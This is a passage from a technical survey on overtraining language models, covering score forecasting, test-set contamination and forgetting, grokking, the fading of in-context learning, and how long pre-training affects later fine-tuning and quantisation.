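| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning | 1.9 |

A margin of 0.1 nats is wide, because by the corrected Chinchilla law, lowering a compute-optimal model's loss from 2.1 to 2.0 nats takes about 12 times the compute. Many of the forecasts had much smaller errors, but a developer who could rely only on the 0.1-nat margin would have a poor idea of how much more training was needed.

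Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, the APPS programming problems, of which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved only 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this prediction would require a larger model trained on the same text.

Worked solutions provide a third kind of early sign. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) took solutions written by stronger models and measured how well the models being tested predicted each next token. A model that cannot solve a problem may still predict the right step given the earlier ones. The team calculated 80 of these measures, such as how often the next token was among the model's top five guesses, with extra weight on rare words or uncertain points.

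One of their experiments is a direct test of longer training at a fixed size. They fitted curves to early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and predicted its scores after about 18 times as many training steps. These are the errors in percentage points for some of the ten tests:

| Test | From worked solutions | From loss on web text | From compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
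| ARC Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

Using worked solutions halved the average forecasting error, but no method was best on every test. On HellaSwag, the forecast from loss overstated the benefit of longer training. The team chose the measure for each test that extrapolated best within the early checkpoints, and they tried this on only one model. They did not forecast accuracy on the harder reasoning tests, where an early warning would be most useful.

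### Leaked test questions in long training runs

Test questions often end up in training text, because both come from the internet. A model may then do well because it has memorised the answers. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* measured this effect by deliberately adding test questions to the training text and comparing the models' scores on them with their scores on similar questions they had never seen.

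For models trained at the Chinchilla ratio, even a few copies made a large difference:

| Parameters | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

The effect shrank with longer training. For the 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies raised the score by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount of text (m = 2) but made no detectable difference at m = 15.

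This happens because models forget. In another run, the researchers added the questions only between m = 1 and m = 2 and then continued with clean text. By m = 7, even questions that the model had seen 144 times gave no advantage. When they instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, the advantage shrank at first but never disappeared. New text is therefore important for forgetting, and models trained for many epochs may retain more of the leaked questions.

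Larger models also forget test data. Inserting four copies of several tests partway through the training of OLMo-7B raised its scores by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain was gone after 13% of the remaining training. A version with about one-sixth of the parameters forgot in the same way after about one-sixth as many tokens, which suggests that the number of tokens needed for forgetting grows in proportion to model size.

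Weight decay is part of the explanation, because it gradually shrinks the direct contribution of early training. The researchers estimate from the training settings that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training text, but they did not test this on the model.

A heavily overtrained model's good test score is thus less likely to come from a few questions that leaked early in training. Leaks can also distort comparisons between models. With 7 billion training tokens, four copies of a question added 5 points for the 124-million-parameter model and 20 points for the 1.6-billion-parameter one. So if the same questions leak into the training text of a large compute-optimal model and a small overtrained one, the large model's lead may look bigger than it is. Leaks could also make a score forecast fitted to short runs too high for a long one.

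Overtraining does not fully protect against leaked test questions, however. The experiments kept the number of copies fixed while adding clean text, but a developer who collects ten times as much web text may also collect more copies. Copies spread evenly through training had the strongest effect, and there is little time for forgetting when questions leak near the end.

### Which forecasts hold up

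Average scores across tests are the safest to predict. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted separate curves for 17 tests and combined them to predict a model's average score on a set of 22. The forecast was 0.384 and the actual average was 0.387, on a scale where guessing scores zero.

Forecasting scores from loss also depends on the models sharing the same training text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways of getting more training out of limited text, and its results for models of different sizes fell on one curve of average score against loss. But Lourie and colleagues showed that comparisons between training collections can depend on the text used to measure loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama scored higher than models trained on C4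 when both had the same loss on web text, but lower when both had the same loss on computer code. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by loss on web text and by performance on hard tests, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.36.

Most of the successful forecasts of test scores cover an increase in compute of about 4 to 20 times. Meta's forecast for Llama 3 and OpenAI's for GPT-4 covered much larger increases. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on programming problems from models with a thousandth of the compute. Both companies chose which results to publish, and both forecasts were for tests on which weaker models already had some success. For a single test on which every existing model still scores no better than chance, the best evidence so far comes from Snell and colleagues, whose method could forecast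 across at most about a fourfold increase in compute.

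## Whether very long training can bring sudden generalisation

Every forecast so far assumes that a model changes smoothly as training goes on. But some small networks trained on arithmetic can memorise their examples, show no further progress for a long time, and then learn the general rule. Nobody has found such a late change across a whole language model, and training on ever more fresh text lacks the conditions that produce it in small networks. Language models do change abruptly, but the clearest cases come very early in training.

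### Memorising first, generalising later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to do arithmetic with remainders. One task was division modulo 97, which works like arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. Each number was shown as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn from the problems alone how the numbers relate to each other.

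| Training steps | Problems in the training set | Unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | nearly all right | no better than guessing |
| 100,000 | nearly all right | first signs of improvement |
| Nearly 1 million | nearly all right | nearly all right |

The team called this delayed improvement grokking. At 512 problems per step, a million steps is about 110,000 passes through the training set. All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the jump, because the loss on unseen problems rose until about step 100,000 and then fell.

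The delay depends on how scarce the examples are. In another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the network needed about a quarter of all the problems to generalise in reasonable time. Near that point, removing another percentage point of the problems lengthened the time to generalise by 40–50%. With plenty of examples, scores on seen and unseen problems rose more or less together. The network failed to learn some rules. It never learned x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 in the time allowed, even with 95% of the problems.

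Weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero, had the largest effect of the training settings the team tried. It more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most alternatives. But the run in the table used no weight decay, because the team wanted to show how late generalisation can begin.

### The rule behind the jump

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It generalised after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

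The network had learned to place each number on a circle, so that adding two numbers a and b became adding two angles. It then gave each possible answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113.

The score is highest when c is the right answer. With a single value of k, the best wrong answer scores 99.8% as high as the right one, which is too close to tell them apart reliably. The network therefore added up the scores for five values of k, or frequencies, and the wrong answers' scores largely cancelled out. Removing these five frequencies from the network reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

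Because the team knew the method, they could watch it develop. The network first memorised the training problems, then gradually built the circle method while its score on unseen problems stayed low. The score jumped only after weight decay removed the memorised answers that were interfering. Earlier work, summarised in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), suggests that weight decay favours the general method because that method gives confident answers with smaller parameters than memorisation needs. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise describes memorisation followed by two stages in which weight decay removes noise and refines the general method.

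Power and colleagues saw grokking without regularisation, but Nanda and colleagues did not. Quirks of the optimizer may sometimes have the same effect as weight decay.

A sudden jump in a test score can therefore hide a gradual change inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, points out that if an ability can appear after a little more training, safety tests on unfinished versions of a model offer limited assurance about the final one.

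### Why language models are different

A network that groks has far more capacity than it needs to memorise its training examples. Morris and colleagues put a model's capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, Power and colleagues' network, with about 400,000 parameters, could have stored all its training answers nearly 50 times over, while Llama 3 8B could store only about 1/1,500 of the unpredictable information in its 15 trillion training tokens. Training on more fresh text makes this fraction smaller, so overtraining moves a model away from the conditions for grokking.

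Language models also have a much smaller gap between their performance on training text and on new text. A model is usually trained on each passage once or a few times, so its loss on the next batch already measures how well it predicts new text. If it suddenly learned a widely useful rule, that loss would drop. It could still learn a rule that matters for only a few tokens without a visible change in the average loss, so researchers also look at individual skills.

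Repeating a small body of text many times is more like the grokking experiments, but long repetition doesn't guarantee generalisation either. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a model with 10.6 million parameters, trained on addition and subtraction for 1.5 million steps, got about 98% of familiar problems right but none of the 40 held-out problems that combined 5 and 7. *Omnigrok* (2022) found grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was fairly weak and needed a slightly unusual training set-up.

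### Searches in real training runs

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained about once on most of its text. At ten evenly spaced checkpoints, they compared its loss on samples of training text with its scores on questions about mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. They reported "local" grokking, in which the loss on one group of texts levelled off and scores on a related group of questions jumped some time later. The delay was longer for harder material. They found no single moment when the whole model switched from memorising to generalising.

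Much of this leap follows from their method. They grouped questions by the checkpoint from which the model always answered them correctly, so each group's score had to jump at its own checkpoint even if overall accuracy rose smoothly. They also counted a text as memorised once its loss was low and stable, though they acknowledge that this can happen before the model has trained on that text. In those cases, the low loss comes from generalisation.

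After the loss on a group of texts levelled off, the model in the study kept changing, sending related texts through increasingly similar sets of experts. Two measures of these routes correlated with test scores at 0.92 or higher in absolute value in every subject, while the correlations for training loss ranged from near zero to 0.79. However, with at most ten checkpoints, any two quantities that move steadily in one direction will correlate strongly.

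Other studies found sharper changes much earlier in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) measured how much better models predict the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, which shows how much they benefit from the earlier text. This advantage rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed constant. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), Pythia-1B's accuracy on a grammar test rose from chance to more than 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. For this model, 4 billion tokens is only 4 tokens per parameter, a fifth of the Chinchilla ratio.

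The same paper also tracked OLMo-1B through much longer training. The model's accuracy on grammar was mostly flat from 33 billion to 3 trillion tokens, or about 33 to 3,000 tokens per parameter, although its internal activations kept changing. Grammar is a weak test for sudden late gains, because models learn most of it early.

Niu, Dutta and colleagues (*Illusion or Algorithm?*, 2025) tested whether Pythia models could continue a sequence of random tokens that had appeared earlier in the prompt. The ability appeared suddenly between training steps 512 and 1,000, after about 1 to 2 billion tokens, and the jump remained when the team measured the probability of the right token instead of accuracy. A harder task, translating a word after seeing a few examples, improved gradually until late in training.

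The final Pythia models also show what long training did for the smallest ones. All of them saw 300 billion tokens:

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | m | Copying accuracy, ten-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 21,400 | 1,070 | 3.0% |
| 31 million | 9,700 | 480 | 1.6% |
| 70 million | 4,300 | 210 | 4.8% |
| 160 million | 1,900 | 94 | 51.8% |
| 410 million | 730 | 37 | 99.3% |

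At an overtraining factor of 1,000, the smallest model still hadn't learned an ability that a larger one learned within its first few billion tokens. The comparison is somewhat unfair to small models, because the small Pythia models got worse late in training for reasons that may be specific to their design. But the larger models didn't learn a fully general rule either. They copied common tokens better than rare ones, and this gap hardly changed after about step 20,000, with 86% of training remaining.

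### The catapulting proposal

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, which he labels a speculative proposal, the writer Gwern Branwen uses grokking to argue for a very different way of training language models. He starts from several puzzles. People learn from far less text than language models do and remember much less of it, yet make fewer baffling mistakes. Tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can fool an image classifier but rarely fool a person. Branwen suggests that too much memorisation hinders abstraction. Ordinary training settles on the nearest solution that predicts the text well, which is largely a collection of memorised facts and shortcuts, while a solution that generalises as people do may lie much further away.

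To reach it, he would train a model of perhaps 100 trillion parameters on about 100 million words, chosen to be as varied as possible. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, would repeatedly rise very high and then fall. The high rates would throw the model out of its current solution, hence "catapulting", and the low rates would let it settle into a better one. He expects performance on truly new problems to stay flat for a long time, until many skills appear together.

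This is the reverse of overtraining. Counting each word as one token, the model would have one distinct token for every million parameters, 20 million times fewer than the Chinchilla ratio. One pass would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the compute used to train Chinchilla. If the model took 10,000 passes, as Nanda and colleagues' network did, the total would be about 16 times the compute Meta used for its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

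Branwen proposes a first test that needs much less compute. It uses arithmetic, because language models can learn to solve some arithmetic problems without finding the general method. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems, as rated by an existing model or by the number of digits. They would then train small models with different recipes and compare how quickly the error on those problems falls with scale. Catapulted models could be worse on average and still pass if their error on the hard problems fell with a steeper exponent, because they would eventually overtake the others. Researchers could then look inside the winning model for a real arithmetic algorithm.

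Grokking gives the idea some support, because it shows that two solutions can fit the training examples equally well but generalise very differently. Kim and colleagues' heavily regularised models also show that a model can be far too large for its text by the Chinchilla rule and still benefit from being larger. Existing scaling laws are weak evidence about Branwen's recipe, since hardly anyone has trained large language models with cyclical learning rates, let alone at this size.

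Modular addition follows one short rule, but language models must also learn facts, such as people's birthdays, that can't be derived from a rule. This is one reason to doubt that very long training would make them generalise suddenly. Branwen accepts that his model would know few facts and suggests teaching it more afterwards. A harder objection to answer is that grokking slows as examples become scarcer, and eventually fails. A hundred million words may contain too few examples of most skills for a model to learn the right rule, although people seem to manage with about that much. Kim and colleagues' gains were also smooth, with no sudden improvement late in training.

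The full-scale version would be difficult to refute, since Branwen warns that early runs may look like failures because of bugs, poor settings or stopping too soon. The arithmetic test is more useful because it depends on a measurable change in small models.

### In-context learning that fades

Long training can also do the opposite and replace a general method with a memorised one. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the parameters. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that this ability can appear and then disappear while training loss keeps falling.

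Singh and colleagues gave 12-layer transformers eight images of handwritten characters, each with a label, and asked for the label of a ninth. In every prompt, some of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy the label from the prompt. But each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels instead. To see which it was doing, the team tested it with new labels assigned at random in each prompt, which made memorised labels useless. Accuracy rose well above the 50% expected from guessing, then declined as the network came to rely on memory. The team ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps, whereas an earlier study of the same set-up had stopped after 500,000, before accuracy peaked.

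Deeper networks did not prevent the decline, but wider networks and more kinds of character slowed it. Making some characters much more common than others, as words are in real text, delayed it. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters much as weight decay does, seemed to stop it for as long as the team trained the networks. Penalising large parameters also favours the general method in grokking, and in this respect fading is grokking in reverse. The team warned that developers who overtrain small language models could lose in-context learning without noticing, but did not test any large language models.

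Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found why in-context learning faded in a two-layer network. By the end of training, the network had memorised which label belonged to a character, and it searched the prompt for that label and copied it. This method and in-context learning used the same copying mechanism in the second layer, and only the first layer changed its role. The two methods compete, but they also help each other. When the team made memorising useless, the network struggled to learn from context at all. In-context learning persisted when the prompt contained the exact image to be labelled, so whether it fades depends on details of the data as well as the length of training.

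Real language models show a narrow version of this fading. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) replaced words with random vectors that the models had never seen, much like the invented words in "the gluck is wug". They then tested whether they could tell which one was the noun from a model's internal activations. In MultiBERTs, a set of models that learn to fill in hidden words, accuracy rose early in training and fell back to chance by the end. Pythia-1.4B showed the same pattern.

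More ordinary forms of in-context learning seem to last. The 0.4-nat reduction in loss from earlier text stayed constant through training, and the larger Pythia models kept their ability to copy. Niu and colleagues also found that the heavily overtrained Llama 3.1 8B (m ≈ 94) copied ten-token random sequences correctly every time. Text has many rare words and uneven word frequencies, and similar conditions slowed the fading of in-context learning in the image experiments.

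### Telling a transition from a smooth curve

A steep rise on a chart isn't enough to establish a sudden transition. The Pythia project released no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so the jump in copying could be a rapid but gradual rise. A logarithmic axis can also make a slow change look sudden. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* uses a linear axis of training steps and still finds abrupt changes when a model's output turns from random fragments into coherent words. This transition also comes early, long before a model would count as overtrained.

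Convincing evidence of sudden generalisation late in training would need closely spaced checkpoints, a continuous measure of performance, and test questions chosen before anyone had seen the results. The rise in performance should stay just as steep when researchers add more checkpoints. It should also recur in runs with different random seeds, since Zhao and colleagues found that chance alone can determine whether a small model learns a skill.

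The clearest sign of sudden generalisation would be a change in how test scores relate to loss. If overtraining only continues a smooth process, a small model will stay on the same curve of score against loss as larger models trained on the same text. After a transition like grokking, its score would climb while its loss barely moved, until it did better than larger models with the same loss. Fading would take it below the curve. Even at m = 100, Du and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model was still on the same curve as the larger models.

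## How long pre-training affects later fine-tuning and compression

Most of the results so far describe base models, but developers almost always fine-tune a model to follow instructions before they release it, and they often compress it to save memory. Very long pre-training can make small models more fragile in both steps, so that the finished model is worse even though the base model is better. Much of this fragility seems to come from lowering the learning rate near the end of training, which developers can change, but the number of training tokens probably matters too.

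### A better base model that fine-tuned worse

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the same fine-tuning to checkpoints from the training of OLMo-1B, a research model with about 1 billion parameters. The base model kept improving on every test until its training ended at 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an AI assistant, the 3-trillion-token model did 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and 2% worse on the ARC science questions.

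The team called this catastrophic overtraining, meaning that pre-training beyond some point makes a model worse after its parameters are later changed. The term is strong for a drop of 2–3%, but after fine-tuning, the finished model was only about as good as the checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pre-training had brought no benefit.

The damage depended on the task. When the team fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pre-training kept improving its scores on those questions. But longer pre-training also made the fine-tuned model fall further below the base model on some text-only tests, and it lowered the score after fine-tuning on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

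Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but they might still decline with longer training. OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter (m ≈ 125), while a 7-billion-parameter model at 3 trillion tokens has seen only about 430 per parameter (m ≈ 21). The larger model would need 17.5 trillion tokens to reach OLMo-1B's ratio.

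The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the later ones had both seen more text and trained at lower learning rates. Either difference could have caused the decline.

### Why the curve is U-shaped

To separate the two, Springer and colleagues trained their own models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text. Each run had its own learning-rate schedule, which ended at zero. The longest run of the 30-million-parameter model reached about 4,300 tokens per parameter (m ≈ 213).

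They first added random noise to every parameter, scaled to the spread of the parameters' values before training, and measured how much the models' perplexity on web text rose. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained on more text, an effect they called progressive sensitivity.

The perplexity after adding noise is the base model's perplexity plus the damage from the noise. Early in training, the base model improves faster than the damage grows, so the total falls. Later, the improvement slows while the damage keeps growing, and the total starts to rise. This produces a U-shaped curve, whose lowest point comes earlier with more noise.

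A simplified model shows how this can happen. Springer and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear network, which learns the patterns in its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But it also gives the noise one more thing to disturb, which raises the loss by 2dγ²σ, where d is the width of the network and γ sets the size of the noise. The net change is

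2dγ²σ − σ² = (2dγ² − σ)σ.

This is negative for patterns whose strength σ is above 2dγ² and positive for weaker ones. If 2dγ² is 0.1, for example, learning a pattern of strength 1 removes 1 unit of loss and adds 0.1. Learning one of strength 0.05 removes 0.0025 and adds 0.005, so the loss ends up higher than if the network had not learned it. Language models are not linear, so this explains how extra training could do harm but does not prove that it must.

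Fine-tuning did similar damage. When the team fine-tuned their small models with a fixed learning rate, longer pre-training always increased the damage to performance on web text. At high enough learning rates, the final perplexity fell and then rose as pre-training got longer.

In practice, developers choose the learning rate that works best for the new task. When Springer and colleagues did this for six tasks, the harm became less consistent. With the longest pre-training, perplexity on web text got worse after fine-tuning on four of the tasks, including math problems and Python code. Perplexity on the new task itself got worse for only two, both sentence classification tasks. A lower learning rate protects the model's existing abilities but may improve its performance on the new task less. Whether longer pre-training hurts therefore depends on how quickly the best learning rate for fine-tuning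 falls as pre-training gets longer.

### The learning rate as a rival explanation

Other researchers blame the learning-rate schedule more than the amount of text. Their argument relies on sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move away from their trained values. In a bowl-shaped valley with curvature h, each training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. If h is larger than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last, and the model leaves the valley. A high learning rate therefore keeps a model in flatter regions, and halving the rate doubles the maximum curvature at which it can settle.

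Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tested this idea on public checkpoints of five language models. They estimated sharpness by adding a little noise to the parameters and measuring how much the predictions changed. Two of the models, SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, were trained at a constant learning rate for most of the run, followed by a cooldown in which the rate was lowered. Their sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply during the cooldown. When the team fine-tuned each SmolLM3 checkpoint for 500 steps, forgetting of earlier abilities also jumped from the start of the cooldown.

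This timing is hard to explain by the number of tokens alone, but it is only a correlation. In a more direct test, Rofin and colleagues resumed training from a late SmolLM3 checkpoint for 2,000 steps. They kept the learning rate constant in one copy and lowered it to zero over the last 1,000 steps in the other. Sharpness was similar in both and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that the change of training text interfered, and they acknowledge that they have not established cause and effect.

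The cooldown also doesn't easily explain why Springer and colleagues' small models were more fragile after more training, since the learning rate ended at zero in all of them. But a longer run spends more steps at low learning rates, so this comparison doesn't completely separate the effects of the cooldown and the amount of training either.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tried leaving out the cooldown altogether. The table compares their models with the best result from any schedule that lowered the learning rate. A higher loss is worse, and the scores are in percentage points:

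| Model | Loss before fine-tuning | Scores before fine-tuning | Scores after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| The same, plus 500 billion tokens of higher-quality text | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The gains after fine-tuning are modest, but all four are in the same direction. The most striking result is at 8 billion parameters, where the model with the higher loss did better after fine-tuning despite a gap of 0.127 nats. By the corrected Chinchilla law, that gap is about four times as much as unlimited extra text could still take off the loss of Llama 3 8B. Schedules that lowered the learning rate left the 1-billion-parameter model in regions two to three times as sharp. Yano and colleagues compared schedules at the same number of tokens, so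 their results show that a cooldown can hurt fine-tuning but do not show that training without one could continue indefinitely without harm.

Developers can also limit the damage during fine-tuning by using a lower learning rate. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1 billion parameters at different learning rates and compared them once they reached the same loss on the fine-tuning data. By this measure the models had learned the new material equally well, but those with lower rates had kept more of their earlier abilities. This counts against the simplest explanation of catastrophic overtraining, that a small model full of pre-training knowledge has no room for anything new.

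Another remedy is to make the change of training data less abrupt. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, started fine-tuning with the pre-training objective and moved gradually to the new one:

J = (1 − α) × J_old + α × J_new,

where α rises steadily from 0 to 1. This made overtrained OLMo-1B checkpoints less fragile, although they had gone through exactly the same pre-training.

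### Training for flatter solutions

If sharpness makes a model fragile, a developer could try to reduce it during pre-training. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from an approximation that holds for small changes to the parameters:

rise in pre-training loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature in that direction.

They used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Ordinary training calculates each update to lower the loss at the current parameters. SAM first moves a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, calculates the update there, and applies it to the original parameters. This favours solutions where nearby parameters also have a low loss, but roughly doubles the compute for each step.

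The main experiments used models with 20 million to 150 million parameters. A 60-million-parameter model was pre-trained in two ways, with and without SAM, on 192 billion tokens (3,200 per parameter) and then fine-tuned on computer code. When both versions had learned the code equally well, loss on web text had risen by about 0.5 nats with ordinary pre-training but only 0.1 with SAM.

SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pre-training. Ordinary models eventually lost so much in fine-tuning that they ended up worse than models with less pre-training, despite starting from a better base. On code, music and math data, the SAM models kept improving up to the longest runs. SAM therefore removed the harmful part of the U-shaped curve in these tests, but it may only have moved it beyond the longest runs, because curvature still rose with more tokens, though more slowly.

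A higher peak learning rate and a shorter cooldown also reduced the damage from fine-tuning. The base model did best when the cooldown took up 20% of training, but the fine-tuned model did best at 5%, the shortest cooldown the team tried.

Watts and colleagues then tested SAM on a model of more practical size, OLMo-2-1B. The model had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and they used SAM only for a final 50 billion, about 1% of the total. Before fine-tuning, its average score was slightly lower with SAM than with the standard method (42.9 against 43.2). But with SAM it lost 31% less of its earlier ability after training on one set of math problems, 22% less after another, and 35% less after instruction tuning. These reductions are useful, though most of the damage remained. The team's accounts are inconsistent about whether SAM helped with music data.

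Curvature also doesn't fully explain the damage. The approximation above usually overestimated the rise in loss, and it became less accurate for models that were pre-trained for longer.

### Storing parameters with fewer bits

Quantisation means storing each parameter with fewer bits. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller size matters most for the small, heavily overtrained models that developers want to run on phones and laptops. Quantisation also rounds the parameters, which shifts each one slightly, much like the noise in Springer and colleagues' test.

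Kumar and colleagues (2024) and Ouyang and colleagues (2024) concluded that quantisation does more damage the longer a model has trained relative to its size. If so, an overtrained model would lose part of what it gained from the extra text when compressed. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that both studies confused the effect of more text with the effect of the learning rate.

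One study quantised hundreds of checkpoints from six families of public models. For SmolLM3, the damage from 4-bit quantisation rose early in training and then hardly changed up to 10 trillion tokens, or about 3,300 per parameter. It jumped when the learning rate began to fall, as sharpness did in Rofin and colleagues' measurements.

In a controlled experiment, the team trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and started separate cooldowns after different amounts of text. After cooldown, 4-bit storage did similar damage to all the versions trained on 12 billion to 100 billion tokens. This is good evidence against a strict link between tokens and damage, but it covers only 75 to 625 tokens per parameter (m ≈ 4 to 31).

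When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' work with the older cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, damage again increased with the number of training tokens. With a constant rate and a short cooldown, damage stayed level for the 160-million-parameter model but still grew slowly for the 70-million-parameter model.

Watts and colleagues tested higher ratios of training text to model size, up to 3,200 tokens per parameter. Their 60-million-parameter models became most sensitive to 4-bit storage at the largest amounts of text, even when the cooldown took up only the last 10% of training. The learning rate may therefore explain most of the damage at moderate ratios, while the amount of text also matters for very small models at high ratios.

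SAM also reduced this damage. At the highest token counts, 4-bit storage raised the loss of 60-million-parameter models trained with SAM only a third to a half as much as it did for those trained the ordinary way. For OLMo-2-1B, SAM made the drop in test scores 40% smaller.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found two ways to reduce the harm from quantisation with little or no extra compute. One is to use a higher learning rate. In some cases, two rates gave about the same loss at full precision, but the model trained at the higher rate was better after quantisation. The other is to average the parameters of several checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate, instead of adding a cooldown. The averaged model was worse than the models trained with a cooldown at full precision, but better than all of them at 3 bits.

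Later training can also change how much quantisation harms a model. In SmolLM3, training on longer documents reduced the harm, a stage meant to teach reasoning greatly increased it, and fine-tuning then reversed some of that increase. A test on the base model alone is therefore a poor guide to how well the released version will compress.

### Comparing finished runs

The best way to study long pre-training is to compare models that each completed their own schedule. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) compared more than 100 such models, most with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters. They trained the models on up to 320 billion tokens of web text, then put some through further training on mathematics, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

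Before fine-tuning, the gains levelled off at around 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. The 1-billion-parameter model's average score rose from about 46% to 52% between 20 billion and 80 billion tokens, then by less than a percentage point with the next 80 billion. The Chinchilla law predicts some levelling off. In its corrected version, loss falls by 0.14 nats between 20 billion and 80 billion tokens and by 0.05 nats between 80 billion and 160 billion.

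Qi and colleagues concluded that the benefit also runs out after post-training, but their figures are more mixed. These are the scores of the 1-billion-parameter model after all stages. "Majority" means that the most common of 16 answers was correct, and pass@16 means that at least one was:

| Web text | Tokens per parameter | Math, majority | Math, pass@16 | Other reasoning, majority | Other reasoning, pass@16 |
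|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion tokens | 80 | 21.4% | 45.4% | 31.0% | 65.3% |
| 160 billion tokens | 160 | 22.5% | 45.1% | 31.6% | 64.9% |
| 320 billion tokens | 320 | 25.0% | 49.0% | 29.9% | 62.6% |

Math scores were still rising at 320 tokens per parameter. Scores on other kinds of reasoning, which the fine-tuning had not covered, fell by about two points. That fits the idea that overtrained models lose more of their other abilities in fine-tuning. But the drop is small, and OLMo-1B began to decline only at about eight times as many tokens per parameter, so the drop may have a different cause.

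In the same experiments, a small overtrained model beat a larger one that used the same pre-training compute. The 1-billion-parameter model, trained on 320 billion tokens, scored 25.0% on math by majority vote, while a 4-billion-parameter model trained at the Chinchilla ratio, on 80 billion tokens, scored 20.0%. This agrees with Roberts and colleagues' finding that small overtrained models kept their advantage after fine-tuning. However, the result depends on the compute budget, since doubling the larger model's pre-training text raised its score to 34.8%.

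Qi and colleagues also tested whether a checkpoint from the middle of a long run can stand in for a finished shorter run. They compared a model whose pre-training ended at 40 billion tokens with a checkpoint taken at the same point in a 160-billion-token run. They fine-tuned both and tested them on the easiest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The finished model solved 18.0% of them within 16 attempts and the checkpoint solved 9.4%, although their scores before fine-tuning were almost the same.

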